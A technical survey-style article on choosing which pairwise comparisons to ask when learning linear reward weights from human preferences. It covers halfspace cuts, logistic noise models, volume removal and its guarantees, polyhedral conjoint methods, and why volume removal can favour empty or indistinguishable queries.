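# Choosing Which Comparisons to Ask When Learning Linear Reward Weights from Preferences

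## How one comparison cuts the space of possible reward weights

Preference-based reward learning is a way to find out what a person wants from a robot by repeatedly showing the person two behaviours and asking which is better. From the answers, the robot estimates a reward function, a rule that gives every behaviour a number, and then acts to make that number large.

Asking a person to demonstrate a behaviour or to score it is more obvious than asking for comparisons, but both methods have problems. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, notes that people cannot steer the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and that a driver can show a car how she drives but not how she wants to be driven. According to Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, people think they want an autonomous car that drives like them but actually want a more defensive one.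 As for scoring, Stanford AI Lab doubts that anyone watching a robot grasp an object could reliably rate the grasp from 0 to 10.

Comparisons are easier for people to provide than demonstrations, but each one gives little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, which describes a software library for these methods, that a pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, a single yes or no. Bıyık (2022) observes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows an action at every time step, while a comparison yields one verdict on two whole behaviours. People will answer only so many questions, so the robot's choice of questions matters. Researchers disagree about what makes a good question, but they use the same geometry, described next.

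### The reward as a weighted sum

In a driving example, a car shares the road with one other car. A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, here a few seconds of driving. Four features, written φ, summarise it: how well the car's heading lines up with the road, how close it keeps to the centre of its lane, its speed, and its distance to the other car. Each feature is usually a sum over the trajectory's time steps. Basu and colleagues used seven features for driving. Their additions included a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing.

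The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R = w·φ, where the weights w record how much the person cares about each. Suppose trajectory A overtakes and trajectory B stays behind, with every feature scaled so that more is better:

- φ(A) = (0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3) for heading, lane keeping, speed and distance
- φ(B) = (1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6)

Someone with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) gives A a reward of 0.81 and B a reward of 1.07, and so prefers B, staying behind.

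The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns only the weights. Stanford AI Lab calls this assumption mild because a neural network could compute the features, but that helps only if those features cover what the person cares about. Sadigh concedes that the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, or that the designers may have left one out. In either case, no number of answers will lead to the true reward. Everything below assumes the features are right.

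### From an answer to a halfspace

If the person prefers A to B, then w·φ(A) > w·φ(B). Move everything to one side:

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0, or w·ψ > 0.

The feature difference ψ is the features of the first trajectory minus those of the second. In the example, ψ = (−0.2, −0.4, 0.4, −0.3) and w·ψ = −0.26, so B has the higher reward. For a driver in a hurry, with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), w·ψ = +0.23, so that driver picks A.

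The robot knows ψ, because it computed both trajectories, but it does not know w. The equation w·ψ = 0 describes a hyperplane in the space of possible weights, which is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. This hyperplane is perpendicular to ψ and divides the space into two halfspaces, one containing the weights that imply the answer "A" and the other containing those that imply "B". If the person answers honestly and makes no mistakes, the robot can keep the halfspace that matches the answer and discard the other. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) codes the answer as +1 or −1, the sign of w·ψ, which is all that a comparison without mistakes reveals.

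Each of these hyperplanes passes through the origin, since w = 0 satisfies w·ψ = 0. A cut can therefore separate weight vectors that point in different directions, but not ones that differ only in length. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every reward by ten and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so error-free answers depend only on the direction of w.

This leaves the length of w free, so researchers constrain it by convention. Sadigh restricts w to the unit ball, all vectors of length at most 1, and starts with every point in it equally likely. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, put w on the surface of the ball, where every vector has length exactly 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) keeps each weight between −1 and 1, which turns a set of faultless answers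 into a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. The choice between the ball and its surface makes no difference to a clean cut, because a hyperplane through the centre divides both in the same proportions.

### Two features, drawn as an angle

Suppose the reward has two features, distance to the other car and speed, and the person wants more of both, so neither weight is negative. We can write the weights as w = (cos θ, sin θ). The possible weights then form a 90-degree arc, from θ = 0°, where the person cares only about distance, to θ = 90°, where they care only about speed.

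Suppose the first question has ψ = (1, −1), so trajectory A keeps one unit more distance than B and is one unit slower. The cut lies at 45°, where cos θ = sin θ. If the person picks A, distance matters more to her than speed, and the angles from 0° to 45° remain.

For the second question, the robot divides the remaining arc by offering a different trade, ψ = (−1, 2.4), in which the first trajectory loses one unit of distance and gains 2.4 units of speed. The cut lies where tan θ = 1/2.4, at about 22.6°, almost halfway along the arc. If the person takes the trade, θ lies between 22.6° and 45°, and a third question could be ψ = (−1, 1.5), which cuts at 33.7°. If she refuses, θ lies between 0° and 22.6°. Each answer bounds the smallest gain in speed for which she would give up one unit of distance.

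If one trajectory beats the other on both features, the two entries of ψ have the same sign, so the line w·ψ = 0 misses the arc. The question then rules out none of the possible weights, and the robot can predict the answer before asking.

Ten perfect halvings leave 1/1024 of the space, about 0.1%, which on the arc is less than a tenth of a degree. Mirenzi and Admoni measure progress in bits. A cut that removes half of the remaining weights counts as one bit, and a cut that removes three quarters counts as two. Bits from successive cuts add because the surviving fractions multiply.

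When there are more features, that 0.1% can still include quite different drivers, because a small share of a high-dimensional sphere can span a wide angle. With seven features and weights of either sign, if the surviving 0.1% of directions formed a round patch, its edge would lie about 25 degrees from its centre.

### When the person can be wrong

People make mistakes, hesitate and contradict themselves, and with hard cuts, one wrong answer permanently removes the true weights. If a person answers wrongly one time in ten, the chance that the true weights remain after ten hard cuts is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

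The usual remedy is a choice model, which assigns a probability to each answer given the weights. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the logistic one:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

When the two trajectories have equal reward, w·ψ = 0 and each is chosen with probability 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, A is chosen with probability 73%, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 95%. The formula equals exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), which some authors call the softmax or Bradley–Terry model.

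Bayes' rule then replaces the cut. The robot holds a belief, a probability distribution over weights. After each answer it multiplies the belief at every w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

new belief(w) ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief(w).

An answer raises the probability of weights that made it likely and lowers the probability of weights that made it unlikely, but never to zero. If one mistaken answer lowers the probability of a region, later answers can raise it again. These methods assume that answers are independent given the weights, so the order of the answers doesn't affect the final belief.

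The cut is softer when rewards are smaller. In the first question on the arc, ψ = (1, −1), all 90 degrees were equally likely and w had length 1. Under the logistic model, a person who cares only about distance has a 73% chance of choosing A, and a person who cares only about speed has a 27% chance. An answer of A raises the share of belief below 45° from 50% to about 63%, whereas a hard cut would raise it to 100%. If the same person's rewards were five times larger, the share would reach about 87%.

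The length of w cannot be learned from faultless answers, but it matters under the logistic model. When w is short, the person's choices are close to coin flips, and they become more decisive as w gets longer. Sadigh remarks that the scale of w does not change the preference. This is true of which trajectory has the higher reward, but not of how reliably the person picks it. Basu and colleagues represent this reliability with a separate number, the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the rewards inside the exponentials, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. In a pilot with a few users, they estimated an average β of 1.6 for plain comparisons.

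When they also asked users which feature had mattered most, the figure for the comparisons rose to 5.65. Basu and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that their method had picked pairs differing in only a few features, which are easier to judge. Most of the users also felt that the extra question had helped them compare. A handful of pilot users is weak evidence for any particular value. But if this one is roughly right, the error rate depends partly on the question, and a robot that assumes it is fixed for each person will misjudge how informative some answers are.

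Simulated studies must also choose a noise level. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* scales the true reward so that the average preference probability is 0.9. Results from a simulation with that much noise, or with none, may not hold for people who are less sure of their preferences.

### Why the belief lives in samples

The belief starts uniform over a ball of weight vectors, and each answer multiplies it by a logistic curve. After twenty answers, it is weighted by the product of twenty curves. No simple formula gives its mean or total mass, and with seven features a fine grid would need an enormous number of points. The standard solution is to represent the belief by a sample of weight vectors, with more of them where the belief is higher. Any average over the belief can then be estimated by averaging over the sample.

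Most of these papers use a Metropolis algorithm to sample weight vectors from the belief. It starts from some weight vector and proposes a small random step. If the belief is higher at the new point, it moves there. If the belief is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. Over a long walk, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its probability. Because it uses only ratios, the total mass of the belief cancels out and doesn't have to be computed. An adaptive version adjusts its step size based on the points visited so far. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the adaptive version because the shape of the belief is unknown, and *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses it with the plain logistic model and a uniform starting belief.

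Sadigh simplifies the computation by replacing the logistic curve with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), where I is the answer, +1 or −1. The new function is a slightly wrong model of how people choose. Weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability, and weights that disagree lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. Whatever the answers have been, the function reaches its maximum of 1 at w = 0, so the walk can start there without first searching for the peak. Both curves are also log-concave, meaning that their logarithms bend only downwards. A product of log-concave functions is log-concave too, so however many answers come in, the belief never splits into separate peaks that could trap the walk.

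Mirenzi and Admoni use a different stand-in, a fixed set of points whose individual weights change. For noisy answers, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* trains an ensemble of reward models and uses their disagreement about a comparison to measure uncertainty.

The robot can also use the samples to predict the answer for any candidate pair by averaging P(A | w) over them. An average near 50% can mean that the cut runs through the middle of the samples, with P(A | w) high on one side and low on the other, or that P(A | w) is near 50% for every sample. The difference matters because an answer in the second case would reveal little about w.

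### Measuring how much the robot has learned

In simulation the experimenter picks the true weights, and so can check the estimate against them. The common yardstick is the alignment score, which Bıyık and Sadigh define as

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (|w_true| |ŵ|),

where ŵ is the mean of the belief. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0.99 means about 8 degrees apart, and 0.9 about 26 degrees.

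The alignment score does not reflect how spread out the belief is. Suppose ψ for a single hard cut points exactly along the true weights. Half of all directions survive, but by symmetry their mean also points along the true weights, so the score is 1. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore average the cosine over the whole belief instead of taking the cosine of the average. With two features of either sign, the half circle left by this cut scores only about 0.64 on their measure. Two papers that both report "alignment" may be using different measures.

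Their version of the score helps estimate how many questions a robot needs. They prove that narrowing the region enough for high alignment takes a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to the number of features, but the bound is too loose to give usable counts. In their simulations with 10 to 30 features, a learner that always chose the most even cut of its belief needed about 1.6 questions per feature to reach an expected alignment of 0.8, or about 16 questions for 10 features and nearly 50 for 30. The simulation allowed any cut, even one that no two real trajectories could produce.

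### Why the choice of question matters

Basu and colleagues describe drawing pairs at random from a set as the simplest option. This works tolerably well early on, because almost any cut through a wide belief removes a good part of it. But after five perfect halvings, the arc is down to 2.8 degrees. If random pairs spread their cuts evenly over the original 90 degrees, only one in 32 lands inside the part still in doubt, and the robot could already predict the person's answers to the other 31.

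After ten questions, random cuts on the arc leave, on average, about 15 degrees around the true weights, while chosen cuts leave less than a tenth of a degree. The figure for chosen cuts is a best case, because it assumes that the person never errs and that a suitable pair is always available. A real robot can only show trajectories that obey its own dynamics, so the best cut may not be available. Bıyık and Sadigh searched among half a million pairs sampled in advance, while Sadigh optimised directly over the car's controls.

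A hyperplane that passes through the belief but splits it very unevenly gives little information on average. If 99% of the belief lies on one side, the answer will almost always be the expected one, which removes only 1% of the belief. Once in a hundred times, the other answer will remove 99%. The average information gain is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. People also make mistakes, so an unexpected answer may be an error.

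Someone who chooses a question without knowing w can learn at most one bit from the answer. The person answering knows w at least roughly, so Mirenzi and Admoni let her build the pairs. In their simulations, a teacher who knew the true weights and exactly what the learner had already learned needed about 0.8 pairs per feature, half as many as a learner that chose its own pairs. In most of the literature the robot chooses the questions, and there are three main views on what it should ask.

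*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposes the oldest of the three criteria, volume removal, which picks the comparison expected to remove the most unnormalised probability mass from the belief. Bıyık and colleagues present information gain as a fix for volume removal's failures. It picks the comparison whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights, given that the person may be unsure. Under the third criterion, regret, the robot should ask about the sets of weights for which acting on one when another is true would lose the person the most reward.

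## The case for removing the most weight space

If each answer removes part of the weight space, and the robot has finished learning when only weights close to the person's own remain, it should ask the question that removes the most. Sadigh and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for a car that shares the road with other moving agents. The algorithm picks one question at a time, and they proved a bound on how much worse it can do than the best possible plan.

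### What each answer would remove

The robot has to score a question before it knows the answer, and the answer determines which weights go. The volume removal objective therefore scores a question by whichever answer removes less. The robot looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

min { E[1 − p(A | w)], E[1 − p(B | w)] }.

Answer A multiplies the belief at w by p(A | w), the choice model's probability of that answer, so the belief at w loses a fraction 1 − p(A | w). The E averages this loss over the current belief, giving the share of the total belief that answer A would remove. The other term does the same for answer B. The score is the smaller of the two, so a question scores well only if both answers would remove a lot. The 99-to-1 hard cut described earlier therefore scores only 0.01.

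"Volume" here means belief before Bayes' rule rescales it to sum to one. Suppose belief is split equally between two weight vectors. A person with the first would pick A over B 90% of the time, and a person with the second would pick A 30% of the time. If the answer is A, 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 of the volume remains and 0.40 is removed. If the answer is B, 0.60 is removed. The score is the smaller of the two amounts removed, 0.40.

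Under the logistic model, the chances of A and B add up to one, so the mass that answer A removes equals the predicted chance of answer B. The best question is therefore the one whose answer the robot can least predict. Stanford AI Lab explains the objective the same way. Scoring by average removal instead of the worse case would give the same ranking. If the predicted chance of A is p, the average removal is 2p(1 − p), which also peaks at p = 1/2.

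### Halving a set of candidates

If people never made mistakes, this objective would reduce to splitting the remaining weights as evenly as possible. That rule is much older than its use in robotics. In classification, the version space is the set of classifiers that agree with every label so far, and an active learner asks for the label that will shrink it fastest. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the general form, in which each of N candidate functions labels every possible query +1 or −1. At each step, the algorithm picks the query that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those that disagree with the answer. Finding the best sequence of queries is NP-complete, but several researchers independently proved that this greedy rule needs at most about log N times as many queries as the best sequence.

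Comparisons fit this scheme, with a weight vector w as the candidate, a feature difference ψ as the query, and the sign of w·ψ as the label. Nowak proves that the greedy rule finds the right one of N candidates in at most about 1.71 × log₂ N queries if the learner can pick any ψ in a cube around the origin. With a million candidates, that is at most 35 queries. The number of features affects the bound through N. Covering the space of weights to a given precision takes exponentially more candidates as features are added, so log₂ N grows in proportion to the number of features.

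A robot cannot choose ψ freely, and Nowak gives an example of how much this can slow learning. If each candidate is a separate interval on a line and each query can only test whether one point lies inside the right interval, a "no" rules out at most one candidate. No algorithm can then do better than checking the candidates one by one.

Nowak also handles wrong answers with a soft version of the method. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate that disagrees by a number β below one half, and the probability of each that agrees by 1 − β. The number of queries is still proportional to log N, but the proof holds only if the error rate for every query stays below a fixed ceiling under 50%. Under the logistic model, the error rate approaches 50% as the two trajectories approach equal reward, so Nowak's guarantee for noisy answers does not apply to these comparisons.

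### The logistic curve and the clipped curve

Bıyık and Sadigh model the person with the logistic curve, but they use Sadigh's clipped curve, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), to speed up sampling from the belief. They use the same symbol for both curves, so a reader could put either one into the objective, and the choice affects which questions score well.

The table gives the scores of four candidate first questions on the two-feature arc from the previous section, with all 90 degrees equally likely and w of length 1. The hard-cut column gives the share of the arc that the less helpful answer would remove if the person never erred.

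| Feature difference ψ | Where it cuts the arc | Hard cut | Logistic score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 45°, the middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| (5, −5) | 45°, the middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| (−1, 2.4) | 22.6° | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| (1, 1) | misses the arc | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The feature differences (1, −1) and (5, −5) cut the arc of weights in the same place, but the trajectories in the second pair differ five times as much. The logistic score is the same for both pairs. The clipped score more than doubles from the first to the second, because a larger reward gap takes more probability away from weights that disagree with the answer. The clipped score therefore favours pairs whose trajectories differ clearly.

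The robot can already predict the answer to the question in the last row, but the question's logistic score is still 0.22. An answer of A lowers the belief in every weight vector on the arc by between 20% and 27%, and rescaling then restores nearly all of it. The clipped score for this question is zero. It is also zero for a pair of identical trajectories, which *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) identifies as a global optimum of volume removal.

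### Composing the question

Sadigh and colleagues do not choose from a fixed list of trajectory pairs. Their algorithm composes each pair, in a loop:

1. The robot draws a sample of weight vectors from its current belief. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000.
2. It replaces each average in the objective with an average over the sample. The score is now an ordinary function of ψ, and ψ depends on the trajectories, which depend on the controls (such as steering and acceleration) through the dynamics. A quasi-Newton optimiser, which uses the slope of the score to decide where to move, adjusts the controls until the score stops rising.
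3. The person watches both trajectories and picks one.
4. The robot updates its belief with the answer and goes back to step 1.

The optimiser also chooses the starting positions and the other cars' actions, which are the same for both trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues do this because the learned reward depends strongly on the situations the robot asked about. If every question took place on an empty road, the entry of ψ for distance to other cars would always be zero, and no answer would reveal how much the person minds being close to them.

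Composing questions this way is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per question in a driving simulator, and between 96 and 189 seconds in four other simulated tasks, which is why they went on to study batches. The score also has many local peaks, so the optimiser may stop at a poor one.

### What the guarantee promises

Bıyık and Sadigh note that finding the optimal questions is NP-hard, so the robot chooses greedily, taking the question with the best score now without planning ahead. Greedy choices can turn out badly in general, but the theoretical case for volume removal rests on an argument that they can't turn out too badly here.

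The reason is diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, use the example of sensors that each cover part of an area. An extra sensor adds a lot when there are few sensors and less when there are many. Mathematicians call a function f of a set submodular if, whenever a set S lies inside a larger set T, adding the same item e helps S at least as much as it helps T:

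f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T).

Choosing questions differs from placing sensors that always work, because the robot sees each answer before it chooses the next question. Golovin and Krause define an adaptive version of submodularity for this setting, in which the expected benefit of an item, given everything observed so far, never rises as more observations come in. They prove that the probability mass removed from a version space has this property.

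Suppose a single comparison would leave mass a after answer A and mass b after answer B. Under the logistic model, a + b is the total mass before the question. Answer A has probability a/(a + b) and removes b, while answer B has probability b/(a + b) and removes a. The expected removal is therefore 2ab/(a + b), which increases with both a and b. Answers to other questions can only reduce a and b, so asking this question later never increases its expected removal.

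Sadigh and colleagues derive a guarantee from this property, which Bıyık and Sadigh restate. If the greedy robot asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. With the same number of questions, it removes at least 63% as much. If the best strategy uses ten questions, the greedy robot needs about 23 to guarantee removing 90% as much volume and about 46 to guarantee 99%. Golovin and Krause show that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can have a better guarantee for adaptive submodular problems in general.

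The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers the volume removed, while learning depends on the volume that remains. Suppose the best strategy halves the space ten times and leaves 0.1%. Under the guarantee, the greedy robot could still have 37% left after ten questions, which is less progress than two perfect halvings. It must ask about 69 questions before the guarantee ensures that at most 0.2% is left. Actual performance can be far better than the bound. On the arc, the greedy rule halves the space every time as long as suitable pairs exist. The proof also ignores errors from sampling the weights and from the optimiser. It assumes that people follow the logistic model exactly and that the robot updates its belief with the same model, although the algorithm uses the clipped curve.

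The guarantee also does not ensure that the remaining weights are close to the true ones. With three features, the possible directions of w form an ordinary sphere, and two cuts can leave a sliver that runs from pole to pole, like the peel of an orange segment. A sliver 0.36 degrees wide at its widest covers 0.1% of the sphere, about as much as ten halvings would leave. But it contains weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so the robot could still be almost completely wrong about what the person wants.

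The next question could split this sliver lengthwise or across the middle. Both cuts halve it exactly and get a logistic score of 0.50, but only the cut across the middle brings the remaining weights much closer together. The clipped score is higher for that cut, because a lengthwise cut lies so near every remaining weight vector that w·ψ is close to zero for all of them, and the answer removes little mass.

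### Cutting a polyhedron of product preferences

Market researchers addressed the same problem earlier. In conjoint analysis, a company shows people product descriptions and infers from their answers how much each feature matters to them. These weights are called partworths. In the choice-based form, respondents pick the product they prefer. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) treats each choice as a cut through the polyhedron of partworths consistent with the respondent's answers so far.

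They use four criteria for a good question. Neither product should beat the other on everything, and the question should cut through the remaining polyhedron. Both answers should be about equally likely, which they call choice balance. Volume removal lacks the fourth criterion, which is that the pieces left after the cut should be roughly symmetric, so the cut should go across the polyhedron's longest axis.

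To build such a question, the algorithm first finds the analytic center of the polyhedron, the point that maximises the geometric mean of the distances to the boundaries. Finding the polyhedron's longest axis exactly would take too long when there are many features, so the algorithm fits an ellipsoid around the center and uses the ellipsoid's longest axis instead. This axis meets the polyhedron's boundary at two points, each a possible set of partworths. For each point, the algorithm designs the product within a budget that a customer with those partworths would like best.

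The cut goes through the center because each feature's price equals its partworth there. Two products that both use up the budget therefore have the same total value to a customer at the center, who is indifferent between them. In practice, the cut only passes near the center, because real products come from a limited menu of features.

Toubia and colleagues also address the worry that halving produces questions people can't decide. They point out that the two products have equal value only for someone exactly at the center of the polyhedron, and that a respondent elsewhere in it has a clear preference. They saw no fatigue among their respondents. Their argument is convincing while the region is wide, but less so once it has narrowed. The third question on the arc, ψ = (−1, 1.5), was asked when the remaining weights ran from 22.6° to 45°. Under the logistic model, with w of length 1, even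 a person at the far end of that range would pick the trajectory she prefers only 59% of the time.

The main weakness of hard cuts is that they handle wrong answers poorly. Toubia and colleagues address errors only at the estimation stage, where a standard statistical model can allow for them, so errors still influence which questions the algorithm asks next. They expected the method to work best when people answer accurately and differ from one another. Their simulations used questions with four products of four features each, and compared the method with random questions, a standard fixed design and a design tuned on other respondents' answers. It did well in many conditions, particularly when partworths were large, which makes answers more accurate, and when respondents varied a lot. A later paper, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, states that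 the original cuts let response errors propagate, and introduces a probabilistic version that can account for them. The original method is still in use, and *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) builds on it.

Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm uses soft cuts, which reduce the damage from errors. Even so, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes volume removal methods of this kind as highly vulnerable to false answers. This is plausible for mistakes on questions where one trajectory is much better, because such mistakes are very rare under the logistic model. If a person presses the wrong button on a question where the reward gap is 5, the belief at her true weights falls by a factor of about 150 before rescaling. Later answers can repair this, but only slowly.

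### Results from simulations and from people

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their algorithm reached the desired reward faster than both an approach that did not actively choose its questions and one that did not compose new trajectories. They then ran a user study.

Bıyık and Sadigh later tested the one-at-a-time algorithm, measuring progress by the alignment score, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In a simple artificial system, the controls were the features themselves and the simulated person made logistic errors. Averaged over ten runs, the one-at-a-time algorithm did better than all their batch methods, which did better than random questions. But it did poorly in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket, even though the simulated person never made a mistake. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser stopped at poor local peaks.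 If so, the fault is in the search for questions and not in the objective, but a robot that composes its own questions depends on both.

In their own user study, ten people answered 150 questions that the robot selected in batches. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in the scenario tested, where the speed was fixed and the system chose the steering. Most users had similar driving preferences, as in the 2017 study, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The robot remained less certain about these two users' weights. Nobody in this study answered randomly chosen questions, so the results don't establish whether volume removal needed fewer answers than random selection would have.

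The best evidence with real people for shrinking the feasible region quickly comes from marketing. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) developed a polyhedral method for questions that also ask how strongly a person prefers one product. They randomly assigned 330 people to different question-design methods. Each person then received $100 to spend on one of five new laptop bags and kept the change, which let the researchers check predictions against real purchases. The results strongly supported the polyhedral questions and agreed with the team's simulations. In those simulations, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best in every condition with few questions, but a good fixed design did better in some conditions with many questions.

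## Why the largest cut can be an empty or unanswerable question

*Asking Easy Questions* proves that, under the logistic model, volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that compares a trajectory with itself, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. A better search for questions cannot fix this flaw. The paper shows that the flaw also leads the robot towards pairs of different trajectories that people can barely tell apart.

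### The proof

When both trajectories are the same, ψ is zero, and the logistic model gives each answer a 50% chance whatever the person wants. Either answer therefore halves the belief at every w, removing half of the volume. Rescaling by Bayes' rule then restores the original belief exactly.

The theorem covers questions with any number K of trajectories. It uses the average removal instead of the worse of the two cases.

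1. Let P(q) be the robot's predicted chance of answer q, averaged over its belief. Answer q leaves a share P(q) of the volume and removes 1 − P(q).
2. Answer q comes up with probability P(q), so the expected removal is the sum of P(q) × (1 − P(q)) over all the answers. This equals 1 minus the sum of the squares P(q)².
3. The person must pick one of the K trajectories, so the predicted chances add up to 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then 1/K. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K.
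4. If all K trajectories are the same, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever her weights, and the expected removal is exactly 1 − 1/K.

For two trajectories the limit is 1/2, and the worst-case score from the previous section has the same limit.

The 2019 paper calls the identical pair "the" global solution. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), corrects this to "a" global solution, because the identical pair ties with any question whose answers the robot expects equally often. Both papers print step 2 with the average taken after squaring. The limit still holds in that form, but a clean even split would score close to zero, which contradicts the papers' example of a tie.

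A robot that asked ten of these empty questions would learn nothing, but it would reduce the volume to 1/1024 of its original value, as ten perfect halvings would, and fully satisfy the guarantee for greedy volume removal. The journal version acknowledges that this guarantee "does not say much about the learning performance", because it measures volume in the unnormalised belief.

### Why the method worked anyway

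Volume removal did learn people's preferences in earlier experiments. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the optimiser's failure to find the highest-scoring question, a pair of identical options. The score is non-convex, with many local peaks, so the optimiser can stop at a different pair, which may be more informative.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the form of the score supports it. Before the first question, the belief is uniform over a ball, so every weight vector has an equally likely opposite that would give the opposite answer. The predicted chance of each answer is therefore 50% for every pair. All questions score 0.50, and any difference the optimiser finds between them is sampling error.

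Once the belief leans in some direction, the best-scoring questions are the pairs whose two answers are predicted to be equally likely, and these form a surface in the space of feature differences. A pair of identical options lies on this surface, and shrinking any question's feature difference moves it towards that pair. On the two-feature arc, ψ = (1, 1) rules out none of the possible weights and scores 0.22. Dividing it by ten, to (0.1, 0.1), raises the score to 0.47, which is higher than the 0.33 for ψ = (−1, 2.4), even though that question does cut the arc.

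If this account is right, better optimisation could make the method worse. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that poor local peaks explained their disappointing results in the spacecraft and ball-tossing tasks. A stronger optimiser, the natural remedy, might only have found emptier questions because the objective included the logistic curve.

Choosing from a fixed pool of pairs gives partial protection, because random sampling almost never produces an exact duplicate, but it can still produce near-duplicates. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) notes that volume removal is not optimal where trajectories are similar. Its pool for a moon-landing task came from 100 landings by each of ten trained policies, and probably contains many similar pairs. Two trajectories that look different can also have ψ = 0. If the features record only the distance to the other car, passing it on the left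 and passing it at the same distance on the right give the same feature values.

### Different trajectories, indistinguishable to the person

*Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates and has to learn how fast to move. Its belief is uniform over speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, which divides the range in half. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the person can't see the difference between the two speeds, so she is unlikely to answer reliably.

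The person's answer to this question would tell the robot little. Suppose her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second the robot's speed differs from her favourite. If her favourite is 2 m/s, the slower option is better by only 0.2, and under the logistic model she picks it 55% of the time. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s also divides the range at 5 m/s, but the slower option is then better by 5, and she picks it 99% of the time. Averaged over all possible favourites, people would pick the option they prefer 93% of the time with the wide pair and 55% with the narrow one.

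Both questions score 0.50, so the robot has no reason under volume removal to choose the wide pair. This also matters in practice, since participants in the paper's user study rated volume removal's questions as harder to answer.

### Three queries and their scores

Three example queries show where the score goes wrong. Query A shows the same trajectory twice. Query B splits the belief 50/50, and every possible person is 99% certain of her answer. Query C is as easy to answer as B but splits the belief 70/30.

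For query C, the predicted chance of the more likely answer is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. The expected removal is 2 × 0.696 × 0.304, or about 0.42.

The last two columns of the table split each score into its two sources. If p is the chance that a person with weights w picks the first trajectory, the expected removal equals twice the variance of p across the belief plus twice the average of p(1 − p). The variance is large when different weights predict different answers, which makes an answer informative. The second term is large when the person herself is unsure.

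| Query | Expected removal | From differences between weights | From the person's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B: 50/50 split, 99% certain | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| C: 70/30 split, 99% certain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Volume removal ranks the empty query A level with B and above C, although C yields about 0.8 bits about the weights and A yields none. The worst-case version of the score gives the same order, with 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C. All of A's score comes from the person's own uncertainty about the answer. The objective adds this to the uncertainty about the weights, so a question that nobody can answer scores as high as one that cleanly separates people with different weights.

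### When the theorem applies

The proof applies to any choice model whose probabilities add up to 1 and which makes identical options equally likely, not only the logistic model. The probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, meets both conditions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses the probit model with a reward that need not be a weighted sum of features, and the theorem would hold there too. The theorem does not affect its method, which chooses questions by information gain.

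The clipped curve does not meet the first condition. For an identical pair, it gives both answers a value of 1, so the pair scores zero.

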